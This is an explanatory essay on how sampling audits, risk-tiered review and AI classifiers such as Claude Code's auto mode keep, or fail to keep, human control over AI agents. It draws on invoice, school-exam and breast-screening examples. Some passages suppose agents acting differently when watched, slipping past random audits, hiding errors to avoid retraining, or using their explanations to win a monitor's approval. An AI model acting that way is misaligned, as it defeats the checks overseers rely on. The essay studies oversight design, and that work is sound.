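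The claim that human operators left once automation proved reliable can also become true by definition. If people count a machine as proven only when they are willing to use it without an operator, the claim holds whatever the real cause of the operators' departure. Testing it requires measuring reliability separately from acceptance, as AT&T did when it compared the speed and accuracy of its switches with those of its operators. For elevators, the available dates show when automatic ones existed and when people used them, but not when they became as safe as those run by operators.

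The cases also differ in who could block the change. Pilots could strike, and regulators could refuse to certify an aircraft. Telephone operators had a union and the attention of Congress, but neither could make AT&T keep them. The person who approves a coding agent's commands is usually the one the requests annoy, and she can switch them off without asking a union or a regulator. So approval steps like hers will probably disappear sooner than the second pilot, even if the AI is less reliable than an autopilot. The finance director at the invoice company has almost as much freedom, unless her auditors or insurers object.

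### Famous cases and forgotten ones

The elevator operator is a popular example of a job lost to automation because the role disappeared so completely, but that also makes it a misleading guide to the future of human review. The economist James Bessen traced what became of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. Quartz's *Over the last 60 years automation has totally eliminated just one US* reports that he found automation had eliminated only one of them, the elevator operator. According to Fox News, another 32 had disappeared because demand fell and five because their technology became obsolete.

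The objection can hold even if whole occupations survive, though. Bessen counts telephone operators as a surviving occupation, even though AT&T had automated nearly all local calls. A company could likewise keep its accounts clerk for decades after she stopped approving payments. Bessen's count is strong evidence against the idea that automation usually abolishes jobs, but we can learn little from it about how often people stop doing or checking a particular task.

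Choosing examples by their outcome causes a further problem. Wherever automation eliminated a role, a machine was good enough to do the work, so a history of eliminated roles will always seem to show that good machines drive people out. Supporting the objection requires knowing what share of the roles that machines could have taken over actually disappeared. Suppose machines became good enough to replace people in 100 roles, and 20 of those roles disappeared. Studying only those 20 could make removal seem inevitable, even though the other 80 roles remained.

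Aviation can mislead in the other direction, because the second pilot has far more protection than most people who check a machine's work. Airline crews have strong unions and close regulation, and their failures make headlines. A fairer sample would start from review steps that existed at some past date, such as every second signature that a group of banks required in 1980, and trace which remained and why the others were dropped. Much of that evidence is probably lost. When a bank stopped requiring a second signature on small cheques, no strike or crash drew attention to the change, and the census still listed the clerk who used to sign them under the same job title.

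## Checking a sample instead of every case

A bank that stops requiring a second signature on small cheques can still check a sample from its files each month. According to Premise 5, lighter checks of this kind do not preserve control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the opposite view. It accepts that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them, and lists batch review among the ways to oversee agents instead.

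In a sampling audit, a person inspects a randomly chosen share of actions, usually after they have taken effect. The invoice company could use one to estimate its agent's error rate, to decide whether to release a batch of payments, or to discourage misconduct. An audit that works well for one purpose may be nearly useless for another.

Estimating the error rate is the easiest use of a sample. If 400 randomly chosen payments contain no errors, that is good evidence, by the rule of three, that the rate is below 0.75 per cent. The strength of this evidence depends almost entirely on the number of payments checked, so 400 checks are about as informative for a company that makes a million payments as for one that makes 10,000. The larger company needs to check only 0.04 per cent of its payments. A company that has set no target can call any result acceptable. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance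 from Britain's data protection regulator, asks organisations to document the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance.

### Releasing or holding a batch

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed acceptance sampling in the 1920s. An inspector draws a random sample from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the result. The American military used the method to test bullets in the Second World War. The handbook chapter *Test Product for Acceptability* explains that skipping the tests would have risked malfunctions in battle, but testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

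Suppose the invoice agent prepares 500 payments a week and the company holds them until Friday. The clerk checks 80 at random. If at most one is wrong, she corrects it and releases the batch. If she finds two or more, she checks all 500.

Suppose 25 of the 500 payments are wrong. The chance that her sample contains none of them is 420/500 × 419/499 × … × 396/476, or just over 1 per cent, and the chance that it contains exactly one is just under 6 per cent. She would therefore release this bad batch about 7 per cent of the time. Dodge and Romig called this probability the consumer's risk. The table also shows a stricter plan that allows no errors in the sample.

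| Wrong payments in the batch | Chance of release, one error allowed | Chance of release, no errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.2%) | 100% | 84% |
| 5 (1%) | 82% | 42% |
| 10 (2%) | 51% | 17% |
| 20 (4%) | 14% | 3% |
| 25 (5%) | 7% | 1% |

At two minutes each, 80 checks take 2 hours 40 minutes, while checking all 500 payments takes nearly 17 hours. The stricter plan stops more bad batches, but when a batch contains a single error, there is a 16 per cent chance that the clerk will have to check every payment.

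Neither plan detects small changes well. A batch with 1 per cent of payments wrong is worse than the break-even rate of 0.75 per cent, yet the first plan releases such a batch four times in five. Acceptance sampling also helps only if some batches are worse than others. If errors fell at random at a known, constant rate, the 80 checks would give no information about the other 420 payments, and Deming's all-or-none rule would apply. Sampling is worth paying for when something may have changed, such as the model behind the agent.

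The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes the same procedure for office records. If the sample contains too many errors, staff may inspect every record from that period and redo the faulty ones.

### What a larger sample buys

Most audits happen after the payments have gone out. Let *N* be the number of actions, *q* the error rate and *s* the share that the company audits. If errors occur independently and the auditor recognises every one she sees, each action is both wrong and audited with probability *sq*. The chance that the audit finds at least one error is then:

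1 − (1 − *sq*)^*N*

A company that makes 10,000 payments with an error rate of 0.1 per cent would expect ten wrong payments. If it audits 5 per cent of its payments, it has about a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one error. The table assumes that each check costs $1 in labour and causes no delay.

| Share audited | Cost | Chance of finding at least one error | Average number found, out of ten |
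|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 5% | $500 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 10% | $1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 20% | $2,000 | 86% | 2 |
| 30% | $3,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 100% | $10,000 | Nearly 100% | 10 |

Reviewing all 10,000 payments before they go out would cost $30,000, including $2 per payment for the delay. The 5 per cent audit costs a sixtieth of that. Auditing 30 per cent of payments makes it very likely that the company learns of a problem, but still misses seven in ten errors. If the auditor notices only one in five of the errors in the payments she checks, the chance that a 5 per cent audit finds any errors falls from 39 to about 10 per cent.

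Sampling works much better when errors become common. If a model update raises the error rate to one in 50, a 5 per cent audit finds its first error after 1,000 payments on average, or about two weeks. By then the agent has made about 20 wrong payments, costing $10,000. If the company audits half of all payments after each update, it finds the first error after about 100 payments, two of them wrong. A company can therefore keep its routine audits small if it expands them whenever the agent changes.

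### Audits as deterrence

Economists have studied audits mainly as a way to deter cheating. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a potential offender weighs the gain from an offence against the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a clerk could gain $500 by paying a friend's fake invoice, and the company audits 5 per cent of payments. A penalty that costs her more than $10,000 should deter her, and losing her job may well cost her that much.

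Robert Townsend applied related reasoning to lending in 1979. A borrower knows how much his business earned, but the lender must pay to find out. The lender can save money by checking only when the borrower claims he cannot repay the agreed sum. Borrowers have no reason to lie because they know such a claim would be checked, and most of them never face a check.

An invoice agent has no wages or job to lose, so auditing 5 per cent of its payments does not by itself make the other 95 per cent more accurate. Its developer can use the errors found in the audit to retrain it, and could give each one 20 times the normal weight to account for errors in the unchecked payments. The extra weight resembles Becker's rare but heavy fine, but it works by changing the agent, so the agent does not have to anticipate a penalty. An AI system that planned ahead to avoid retraining might respond to the threat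 of an audit, but it would have the same reason to hide its errors.

Becker's argument applies better to firms, because firms can lose money. *Attribute Sampling Plans* notes that suppliers have a reason to improve when customers return batches that fail inspection. The invoice company could likewise demand a refund from the agent's vendor whenever a week's payments fail inspection.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that independent auditors choose a piece of an AI laboratory's research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, the laboratory would have to pause every release that depended on the work. Repeated failures would suspend the team's permission to release anything. If teams failed to understand a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits would have a 99 per cent chance of exposing at least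 one failure. If they failed to understand 5 per cent, 90 audits would be needed for the same chance.

The proposal also cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. Auditing a clerk's approvals might therefore improve them, though auditing the agent cannot have that effect. In both cases, someone else has to impose the consequences of a bad result. A firm that audits itself and keeps the results private has much less to fear from a bad result.

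### Errors that arrive too late or escape

An audit cannot help a supplier whose payment has already gone to a stranger. The company could hold every transfer for a day, so that the clerk could stop any wrong payment in her sample and search the rest if she saw a pattern. But if the hold costs $2 per payment in lost discounts, as the delay from review did, it adds $20,000 to the $500 cost of auditing 5 per cent of 10,000 payments. The hold makes more sense where a delay costs little, and it is unnecessary where the company can easily reverse a payment.

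Rare disasters are harder to catch with a sample. Suppose one payment in 10,000 sends $1 million to a fraudster. A random audit of 5 per cent of payments has a 5 per cent chance of including it, and doubling the audit only raises that chance to 10 per cent. A company that wants to catch 90 per cent of its errors by random checks has to check 90 per cent of its payments.

Sampling can work better if reviewers check unusual cases more often. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing every decision whose confidence score falls below a threshold, plus a small random share of the rest. When a random check finds an error, the threshold rises and more decisions go to the auditor. Over time, this keeps the share of errors that escape auditing close to a chosen target, even if the confidence scores are poor.

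The guarantee is useful only when there are many errors. If random checks cover 5 per cent of the high-confidence decisions, the bound on the gap between the actual share and the target is more than 20 divided by the total number of errors. With 1,000 errors, that is a little over 2 percentage points. With ten errors, it exceeds 200 percentage points, so the bound is useless. Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant for rare errors that limits unaudited errors as a share of all decisions, but it could still let through the one payment that costs $1 million. Both versions assume that the auditor is always right.

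Errors that share a cause, such as the misread supplier layouts that the software vendor Prove AI describes, make an average error rate misleading. Suppose a supplier sends 40 of a company's 40,000 invoices and the agent gets all 40 wrong. The overall error rate is only 0.1 per cent, and a random sample of 200 has an 18 per cent chance of including at least one of the 40. If the auditor instead checks one invoice from every supplier, she will see the fault and can then pull the other 39. A company that samples each supplier and layout separately can therefore find clustered errors and correct them easily.

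An agent might also behave differently when it can tell that someone is checking. The company can remove most of the clues by choosing its sample from real payments after they have gone out. The agent could still learn, for example, that auditors favour large payments, which is a reason to keep some checks random. Even if the company checks a random 5 per cent of payments, an agent that misbehaves only once has a 95 per cent chance of escaping the audit.

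*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and need to assess agents while the agents are running. An auditor who checks an agent's log as well as the final payment can find some errors that the payment alone doesn't show, such as a bad reason for a correct transfer. But she reads the log after the agent has acted, so she can't prevent an irreversible action.

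### Going back to full review

A company can limit the damage from a worsening agent by deciding in advance when to return to full review. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes such a scheme at Recidiviz, a nonprofit that makes software for prisons, probation and parole. One of its tools transcribes and summarises officers' meetings with the people they supervise. At first, Recidiviz staff read every output and allow no more than 20 meetings a week. Later they read 10 per cent, including everything an automated check flags, and allow 200 meetings a week. After full release, they read a sample and no longer limit the number of meetings, and a second AI system evaluates every output.

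If errors stay high for some time, the tool returns to the previous stage. Reading 10 per cent of 200 meetings takes no more work than reading all of the first 20, so sampling lets the service grow tenfold with the same staff. But Inagaki gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot judge how many serious mistakes the sample misses.

### Machine-scored exams in Texas

Texas publishes much more about its results. Since December 2023, a machine-learning program has scored most of the written answers in STAAR, the state's school exams. At least 25 per cent of answers also go to trained people, whose scores replace the machine's, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). The state still described its process that way in September 2026, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve*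 (2026).

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers from that spring's reading and writing exams. The agency sent a random 9.6 per cent of the answers to human reviewers, who did not see the machine's scores. It also sent them answers that looked unusual or that the machine had scored with low confidence, which brought the total to 28.2 per cent.

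On short answers in the random sample, the machine's score exactly matched the human score 87.1 per cent of the time on average, while two human scorers matched each other 84.8 per cent of the time. The comparison may favour the machine slightly, because an expert had already settled some of the human scores. On one tenth-grade question, the machine did worse than people, at 79.5 per cent compared with 84.1 per cent. On essays, its marks for ideas and for grammar and spelling exactly matched the human marks in 49 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the grade and the skill.

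The random sample also helped students whose answers nobody read. The agency refitted the program to the first human scores that came back, then rescored every answer before releasing results. It could do this because students were already waiting for their results, so holding the scores did little harm. The agency told the Austin Chronicle that it also pauses scoring and rescores the affected answers if the program stops matching human scorers well enough. It hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers than the year before, when it used roughly 15,000, and saved about $9.8 million.

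Appeals suggest that a statewide average can hide errors concentrated in one group. By late July 2025, schools and parents had asked for human rescoring of about 21,600 of that year's more than 3 million reading tests, and 28 per cent of those scores changed, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Among third-graders, about 70 per cent of rescored tests received higher scores. These figures are not error rates, because schools choose promising cases, a rescore cannot lower a mark, and people had scored some of the answers the first time. But a fault that mainly affected one grade would produce this kind of concentration. Appeals can also find individual errors that a sample misses, because the affected student has a reason to check, though an unsuccessful appeal costs $50.

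Texas can return to human scoring partly because it still employs thousands of trained scorers. The invoice company's 5 per cent audit takes less than an hour a week, and if the company cut the clerk's job to those hours, it would lose the option of returning to full human review.

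## Sending only the risky cases to a person

A random audit of 5 per cent of payments covers, on average, 5 per cent of the money at risk. The invoice company can cover more of that money with the same number of checks if it can tell beforehand which payments are dangerous. Risk-tiered review is a routing rule that gives each action one of four treatments. The company might allow repeat payments of under $500 to approved suppliers, have software check other ordinary invoices, escalate new suppliers and changed bank details to the clerk, and forbid the agent from raising its own payment limit. The clerk sees only the escalated cases, so the rule protects the company only if the dangerous payments are among them.

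### What a ranking can save

Suppose the company makes 10,000 payments, of which ten are wrong. Five of the errors would cost $10,000 each and the other five $500 each, for a total of $52,500. The clerk reviews 500 payments for $1,500 and catches 80% of the errors among them.

| How the company picks the 500 payments | Share of the possible loss among them | Loss prevented, on average |
|---|---|---|
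| At random | 5% | $2,100 |
| By a score that finds all five expensive errors | 95% | $40,000 |
| By a score that finds one expensive error | 19% | $8,000 |
| By a score that finds only the five cheap errors | 5% | $2,000 |

With the best ranking, reviewing the other 9,500 payments as well would cost a further $28,500 and prevent only $2,000 of losses.

The last row is the worrying one. The score finds half of all the errors, the clerk stops about four wrong payments, and her reviews save slightly more than they cost. The company could not tell from her results that 95 per cent of the possible loss is among payments nobody opened. This could easily happen with a score that predicts only how likely an error is, because it would rank a smudged $40 invoice as risky and a neatly forged change of bank details as safe.

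### When to hand over a case

Computer scientists study this choice as selective prediction, in which a model answers the cases it is likely to get right and abstains on the rest. The break-even rule, applied to each payment separately, gives the cutoff. If a review costs $3 and catches 80 per cent of errors, the clerk should review any payment whose expected loss, the probability of an error multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds $3/0.8, or $3.75. An invoice with a 1 per cent chance of a $200 loss has an expected loss of $2, so it goes through without review. A change of bank details with a one in 2,000 chance of a $1 million loss goes to the clerk, because its expected loss is $500.

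This cutoff requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in 100 of the payments scored at 1 per cent are wrong. If every score were ten times too low, the company would put the expected loss on a payment with a 0.5 per cent chance of losing $5,000 at $2.50 instead of $25, and let it through. The mistake would not matter if the company always reviewed the 5 per cent of payments with the highest scores, because their order would be the same. Calibration alone is not enough, however, because a score that gives every payment the average error rate of 0.1 per cent is perfectly calibrated but gives no way to tell which payments are riskier. Rabanser and colleagues found that current agents were uneven both in calibration and in telling likely errors from likely successes. On customer-service tasks, the agents' confidence mostly failed to separate successes from failures.

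A related approach, learning to defer, also considers how well the person would do. If an invoice is so faded that the agent and the clerk would each misread it one time in ten, handing it over gains nothing. If the agent misreads 3 per cent of Polish invoices and a Polish-speaking clerk misreads only 0.5 per cent, handing them over prevents 25 errors per 1,000. The company should defer when the difference between the two error rates, multiplied by the loss from an error, exceeds the cost of the clerk's time. To estimate that difference, it needs records of how both perform on the same kinds of case, but it gets no new records of the clerk's performance on kinds she no longer sees. Her error rate may also change when routing changes her mix of work.

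### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence about a routing rule comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast-screening programme. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double reading also takes a lot of time from radiologists, who are in short supply.

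Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to a system in which an AI program, Transpara, determined the number of readers. Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, could turn on marks over suspicious areas after first reading the image without them. When the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the mammogram, as in standard double reading.

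Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same version of the program, in which 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers detected by screening were in mammograms with the top score. The program was set to give that score to roughly a tenth of women. If 1,000 women have five detectable cancers, about 4.4 would be among the 100 women with the top score. The other 900 would have about 0.6, so a second reader would have very little to find among them.

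In the trial, only 7.2 per cent of mammograms got the top score. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to the women over the following two years.

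| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists did 44.2 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Finding more cancers is not always beneficial, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. These are the most important misses for a screening programme to avoid, because the cancers tend to be aggressive.

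The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers had set a 20 per cent increase as the most they would accept, and the interval just excludes one that large. The result does not establish that the AI reduced interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* puts the 12 per cent fall near the top of its summary. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably have come to light more than two years later, or never. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade tumours confined to the milk ducts, which is some reassurance about the second possibility.

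Few tests of a routing rule are this strong. The trial assigned women to a method at random, only 172 of 106,106 declined to take part, and the researchers waited long enough to count the cases each method had missed. The Swedish government, a cancer charity and regional cancer centres funded the work. A company that sends only its AI agent's risky payments to a person would rarely learn as much about the payments it let through without review.

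However, MASAI did not test leaving cases without human review, as the invoice company would do with most payments. A radiologist read every mammogram, and the program's score determined only whether a second radiologist would read it too. The radiologists also often overruled the program. Their instructions were to recall women with scores in the top 1 per cent for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of these women.

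The trial also cannot separate the effect of the routing from that of the scores and marks that radiologists received. Hernström and colleagues wanted readers to know the score so that they would miss fewer cancers where cancer was common and raise fewer false alarms where it was rare. This uses the low-prevalence effect by telling people when to expect a target. The scores and marks may explain why detection rose, even though removing most second readings should by itself have lowered it slightly. All the readings took place at one Swedish centre with one version of one AI system, so other screening programmes may get different results. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method anyway, according to Lund University.

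### Dangerous cases with low scores

Transpara's ranking is much weaker on interval cancers, which matter most. In the earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, only 45 per cent of interval cancers received the top score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists were already finding at screening (93.5 per cent, up from 87.1 per cent), but to a slightly smaller share of interval cancers than before (44.5 per cent).

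Screen-detected cancers are by definition those that a radiologist caught. If the invoice company tested its risk score only on errors the clerk had caught, the score would similarly look better than it is. The company would need to include errors found in other ways, such as through supplier complaints or a later audit.

Part of the gap is unavoidable. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found no visible sign of the disease in 82. A second reader would not have helped those women, but a different test might have. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial open to women with a clear mammogram but an AI score in the top 6.9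 per cent, who were randomly assigned to get an MRI scan or not. Likewise, when an invoice shows a suspicious change of bank details, the invoice company could phone the supplier on a number it already had instead of asking a second clerk to check the same invoice.

### Claude Code's automated reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode applies similar tiers to the actions of a coding agent, but most of them involve no person.

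| Treatment | What gets it |
|---|---|
| Allow | Reading and searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which version control can undo |
| Check automatically | Most other actions, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder |
| Forbid | Some categories, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination |
| Return to manual approval | Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session |

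The automatic check, a model known as a classifier, works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. In Anthropic's tests it flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. The second stage reasons at greater length about only the flagged actions, which cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4 per cent. But on Anthropic's 52 real cases of overstepping, the share missed rose from 6.6 per cent after the first stage to 17 per cent after the second. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

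Using the stricter first stage alone would have caused far more interruptions, so Anthropic chose the looser setting to keep users from turning off the checks again. A wrong block causes little disruption in this design, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way or asks the user for permission. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions included a block.

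However, the user gets manual approval back only after repeated blocks, not when the classifier is unsure. If the classifier wrongly allows an action, nobody is alerted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Learning to defer would send these cases to the user, who knows what he meant and can answer in seconds. The extra questions would bring back some of the approval fatigue that auto mode is meant to reduce, but only the user can answer them.

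### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's main evidence from real use is its comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded how severe the harm was, out of 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious at 7 or more, a level Anthropic illustrates with deleting rows from a live database. The gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

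These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report what share of all sessions was flagged in each mode. Suppose it flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 0.063 per cent of all manual sessions and 0.072 per cent of all auto sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer. If it flagged the same share of sessions in both modes, such harm would be less common in auto mode in these data, at least among users who had allowed Anthropic to analyse their sessions.

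The definition of unrequested harm may also favour auto mode. When the classifier blocks an action and the user then tells the agent to go ahead, any damage counts as requested. Damage from the same command may count as unrequested in manual mode, where the user can click "approve" without ever having asked for it in words. On the other hand, auto-mode sessions probably contain more actions, so more can go wrong in each session. Because users also chose their own mode, the comparison cannot show how much harm auto mode prevents, but it is a reason to doubt that manual approval is much safer as people actually use it.

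### Shared blind spots

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to check AI creates false confidence. In their model, human checking costs more when expertise is scarcer and results take longer to appear, while AI checking gets cheaper as computing power grows. Companies therefore switch to AI checks, and more of their work appears to be verified. But if the AI checker fails on the same cases as the AI that did the work, the true quality of the work can fall while its measured quality holds steady.

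For example, suppose an agent gets one payment in 100 wrong and a second model, which checks the payments, misses 10 per cent of ordinary errors. If the two fail independently, one payment in 1,000 goes out wrong. But suppose half of the agent's errors come from a weakness the checker shares, such as accepting any invoice with a familiar logo, and the checker misses all of those. It then misses 55 per cent of errors overall, and 5.5 payments in 1,000 go out wrong. A company that had tested the checker only on planted ordinary errors would estimate its error rate at less than a fifth of the real one.

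The size of the problem depends on how strongly such errors are linked, which Catalini and colleagues do not estimate. Testing a checker on the agent's real mistakes answers part of the objection, because any shared weakness lowers the measured catch rate. Anthropic's 52 cases were real mistakes, but they entered the set because an employee had refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes mistakes that both people and software overlooked.

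Defenders of automated review reply that the alternative is a tired person, who in Anthropic's experiment stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. This is a good answer for users who click through every request, but a poor one for a company that can give a rested expert a few cases a day. Anthropic itself says that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews each action carefully. The argument also relies on averages, which don't show whether reviewers make the same mistakes. Tired clerks at 1,000 companies miss different errors on different days, but if those companies used the same checker, they would all miss the same kind of error until its maker found the fault.

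A company can make shared failures less likely. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the classifier, so the agent cannot use them to get a bad action approved. But when Anthropic described the system, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as the agents it checked. Hiding the explanations does not remove weaknesses that come from similar training. A model from another developer might share fewer of them. A fixed rule, such as refusing any account number that is not in the supplier register, does not rely on a model's judgement, but it catches only the problems its author anticipated.

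### Who decides what counts as risky

In risk-tiered review, the agent chooses the action and a risk score determines whether a person checks it first, so both decisions are delegated. Whether people remain in control depends on who sets the cutoffs for review and whether anyone can tell when those cutoffs are wrong.

The form of the cutoff also affects how many payments the clerk reviews. If she always reviews the 500 riskiest and the number of payments grows tenfold, the share she sees falls from 5 to 0.5 per cent without anyone deciding to trust the agent more. A rule that always escalates the riskiest 5 per cent avoids this, but it doesn't send her extra cases if a bad update makes every payment riskier. A cutoff in dollars sends her more cases when risk rises, provided the score is still calibrated after the update and the company pays for the additional reviews. Catalini and colleagues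 expect that companies will have to ration human checking in any case, because the number of agents can grow much faster than the number of experts.

Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority within one class of action at a time, without treating success in one class as evidence about another, and keeping a permanent minimum of human approval. She also distinguishes between a gate, which can stop an action, and an advisory review, which records an objection while the action goes ahead. By these standards, MASAI left people in charge, since a radiologist read every image and a person always made the final decision to recall a woman. Anyone who used to read each request, however, delegates more by switching to auto mode.

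Premise 5 is too strong as a general claim. Cheaper checks can preserve control when errors are common enough to measure, a risk score can use data that reflect their causes, and people keep checking a sample of the cases the score rates as safe. The premise is more plausible for errors that are rare, new or slow to come to light. Even in breast screening, where there were decades of labelled images to learn from, the researchers had to wait two years to find out which patients the system had missed.

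## Competition, liability and who pays for errors

The invoice company has so far paid for its own mistakes, so it had good reason to keep any review that saved more than it cost. But many companies bear only part of the harm from their AI's errors, and customers or strangers bear the rest. Whether competition puts companies that keep review at a disadvantage, as premise 6 holds, depends largely on who bears the loss.

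Suppose the company starts paying invoices for other small businesses. A wrong payment still costs $500 in total, but the contract leaves $450 of that with the customer. Let *k* be the share of the loss that falls on the company deciding whether to review, which is 0.1 here. Review prevents an average loss of *qdL* per payment, but the company gains only a share *k* of that. It therefore keeps review only if:

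*k* × *q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If a company bears only a share *k* of the loss from each error, its break-even error rate for review is *c*/(*kdL*), where *c* is the cost of a review, *d* is the share of errors that review catches and *L* is the total loss per error. This is 1/*k* times the break-even rate that counts everyone's losses. If reviewing a payment costs $3 and catches 80 per cent of errors, and each error causes a $500 loss of which the company bears a tenth, review is worth its cost to society until fewer than 0.75 per cent of payments are wrong, but the company stops reviewing once the rate falls below 7.5 per cent.

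Between those two rates, the company stops reviewing payments even though review is worth more than it costs. If 5 per cent of payments are wrong, then for each payment, dropping review saves the company $3 and costs it $2 in extra errors, while its customers lose $18. Over 10,000 payments, the company gains $10,000 and its customers lose $180,000.

Competition then favours whichever company has the lower costs of its own:

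| Error rate | Share of the loss the company bears | Cost per payment with review | Cost per payment without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | $8.00 | $25.00 |
| 5% | One tenth | $3.50 | $2.50 |
| 0.05% | All | $3.05 | $0.25 |
| 0.05% | One tenth | $3.01 | $0.03 |

At a 5 per cent error rate, a company that bears all its losses would be foolish to drop review, because a rival that kept it could undercut it by $17 per payment. If both companies bear only a tenth of their losses, the one without review is $1 cheaper per payment. At one error in 2,000, review costs more than the losses it prevents, whoever bears them, so dropping it does no net harm. Premise 6 is therefore most worrying for moderately reliable agents whose errors mostly hurt other people.

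Very large potential losses make review worthwhile for a company even when *k* is small. At one error in 2,000, reviewing a change of bank details that could lose $1 million prevents an average loss of $400. A company that bears a tenth of that loss saves $40 on average for the $3 it spends on review. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. If it has $2 million and an error would cost other people $1 billion, *k* is at most 0.002, and the company stops reviewing at an error rate 500 times higher than society would choose.

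### When unchecked deployment pays

Catalini and colleagues build a model of a whole economy around this gap between private and social cost. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

cost to verify = wage × time until errors show ÷ reviewer's experience

The delay matters because the reviewer remains responsible until the outcome is known. Companies automate a task if that costs less than a worker's wage. They verify the result if that costs less than their verification budget, the most they are willing to spend on checking. This gives four zones:

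| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Matching invoices belongs in the safe zone, because suppliers usually complain within weeks if they aren't paid. A ten-year supply contract may belong in the runaway risk zone. An agent can draft one in minutes, but the company may not discover a bad clause for years. The company uses the draft unchecked if it expects its share of the eventual loss to be smaller than the cost of a proper check.

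Verification gets cheaper slowly, if at all, because reviewers need experience. In the model, people gain experience from routine work and deliberate practice, and lose a fixed share of it each year. If they spend 40 per cent of their time on routine work and 10 per cent on practice, and lose 10 per cent of their experience a year, their experience settles at 5 units (0.5/0.1). If AI agents take over half the routine work and nobody practises more, it settles at 3 units, and verification costs two thirds more at the same wage.

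Catalini and colleagues call the harm that unchecked work leaves to others a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the work looks sound until the fault appears. The harm equals the amount of work agents do, multiplied by the share that nobody verifies and by the degree to which agents depart from what people intended. If agents do 1,000 units of work, people verify 60 per cent of it and their degree of departure is 0.1, the harm is 40 units. If agents do ten times as much work, people must verify 96 per cent of it to keep the harm at 40 units.

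An extension of the model includes the equivalent of *k*. Each company chooses how much effort to put into verification and counts only part of the harm. In the simplest version, where each extra unit of effort costs more than the last but does the same good, a company that bears a tenth of the harm makes a tenth of the effort society would want. Its checking also helps other companies by producing tools and precedents, but it receives nothing for them. If buyers can't tell which work has been checked, they won't pay more for checked work.

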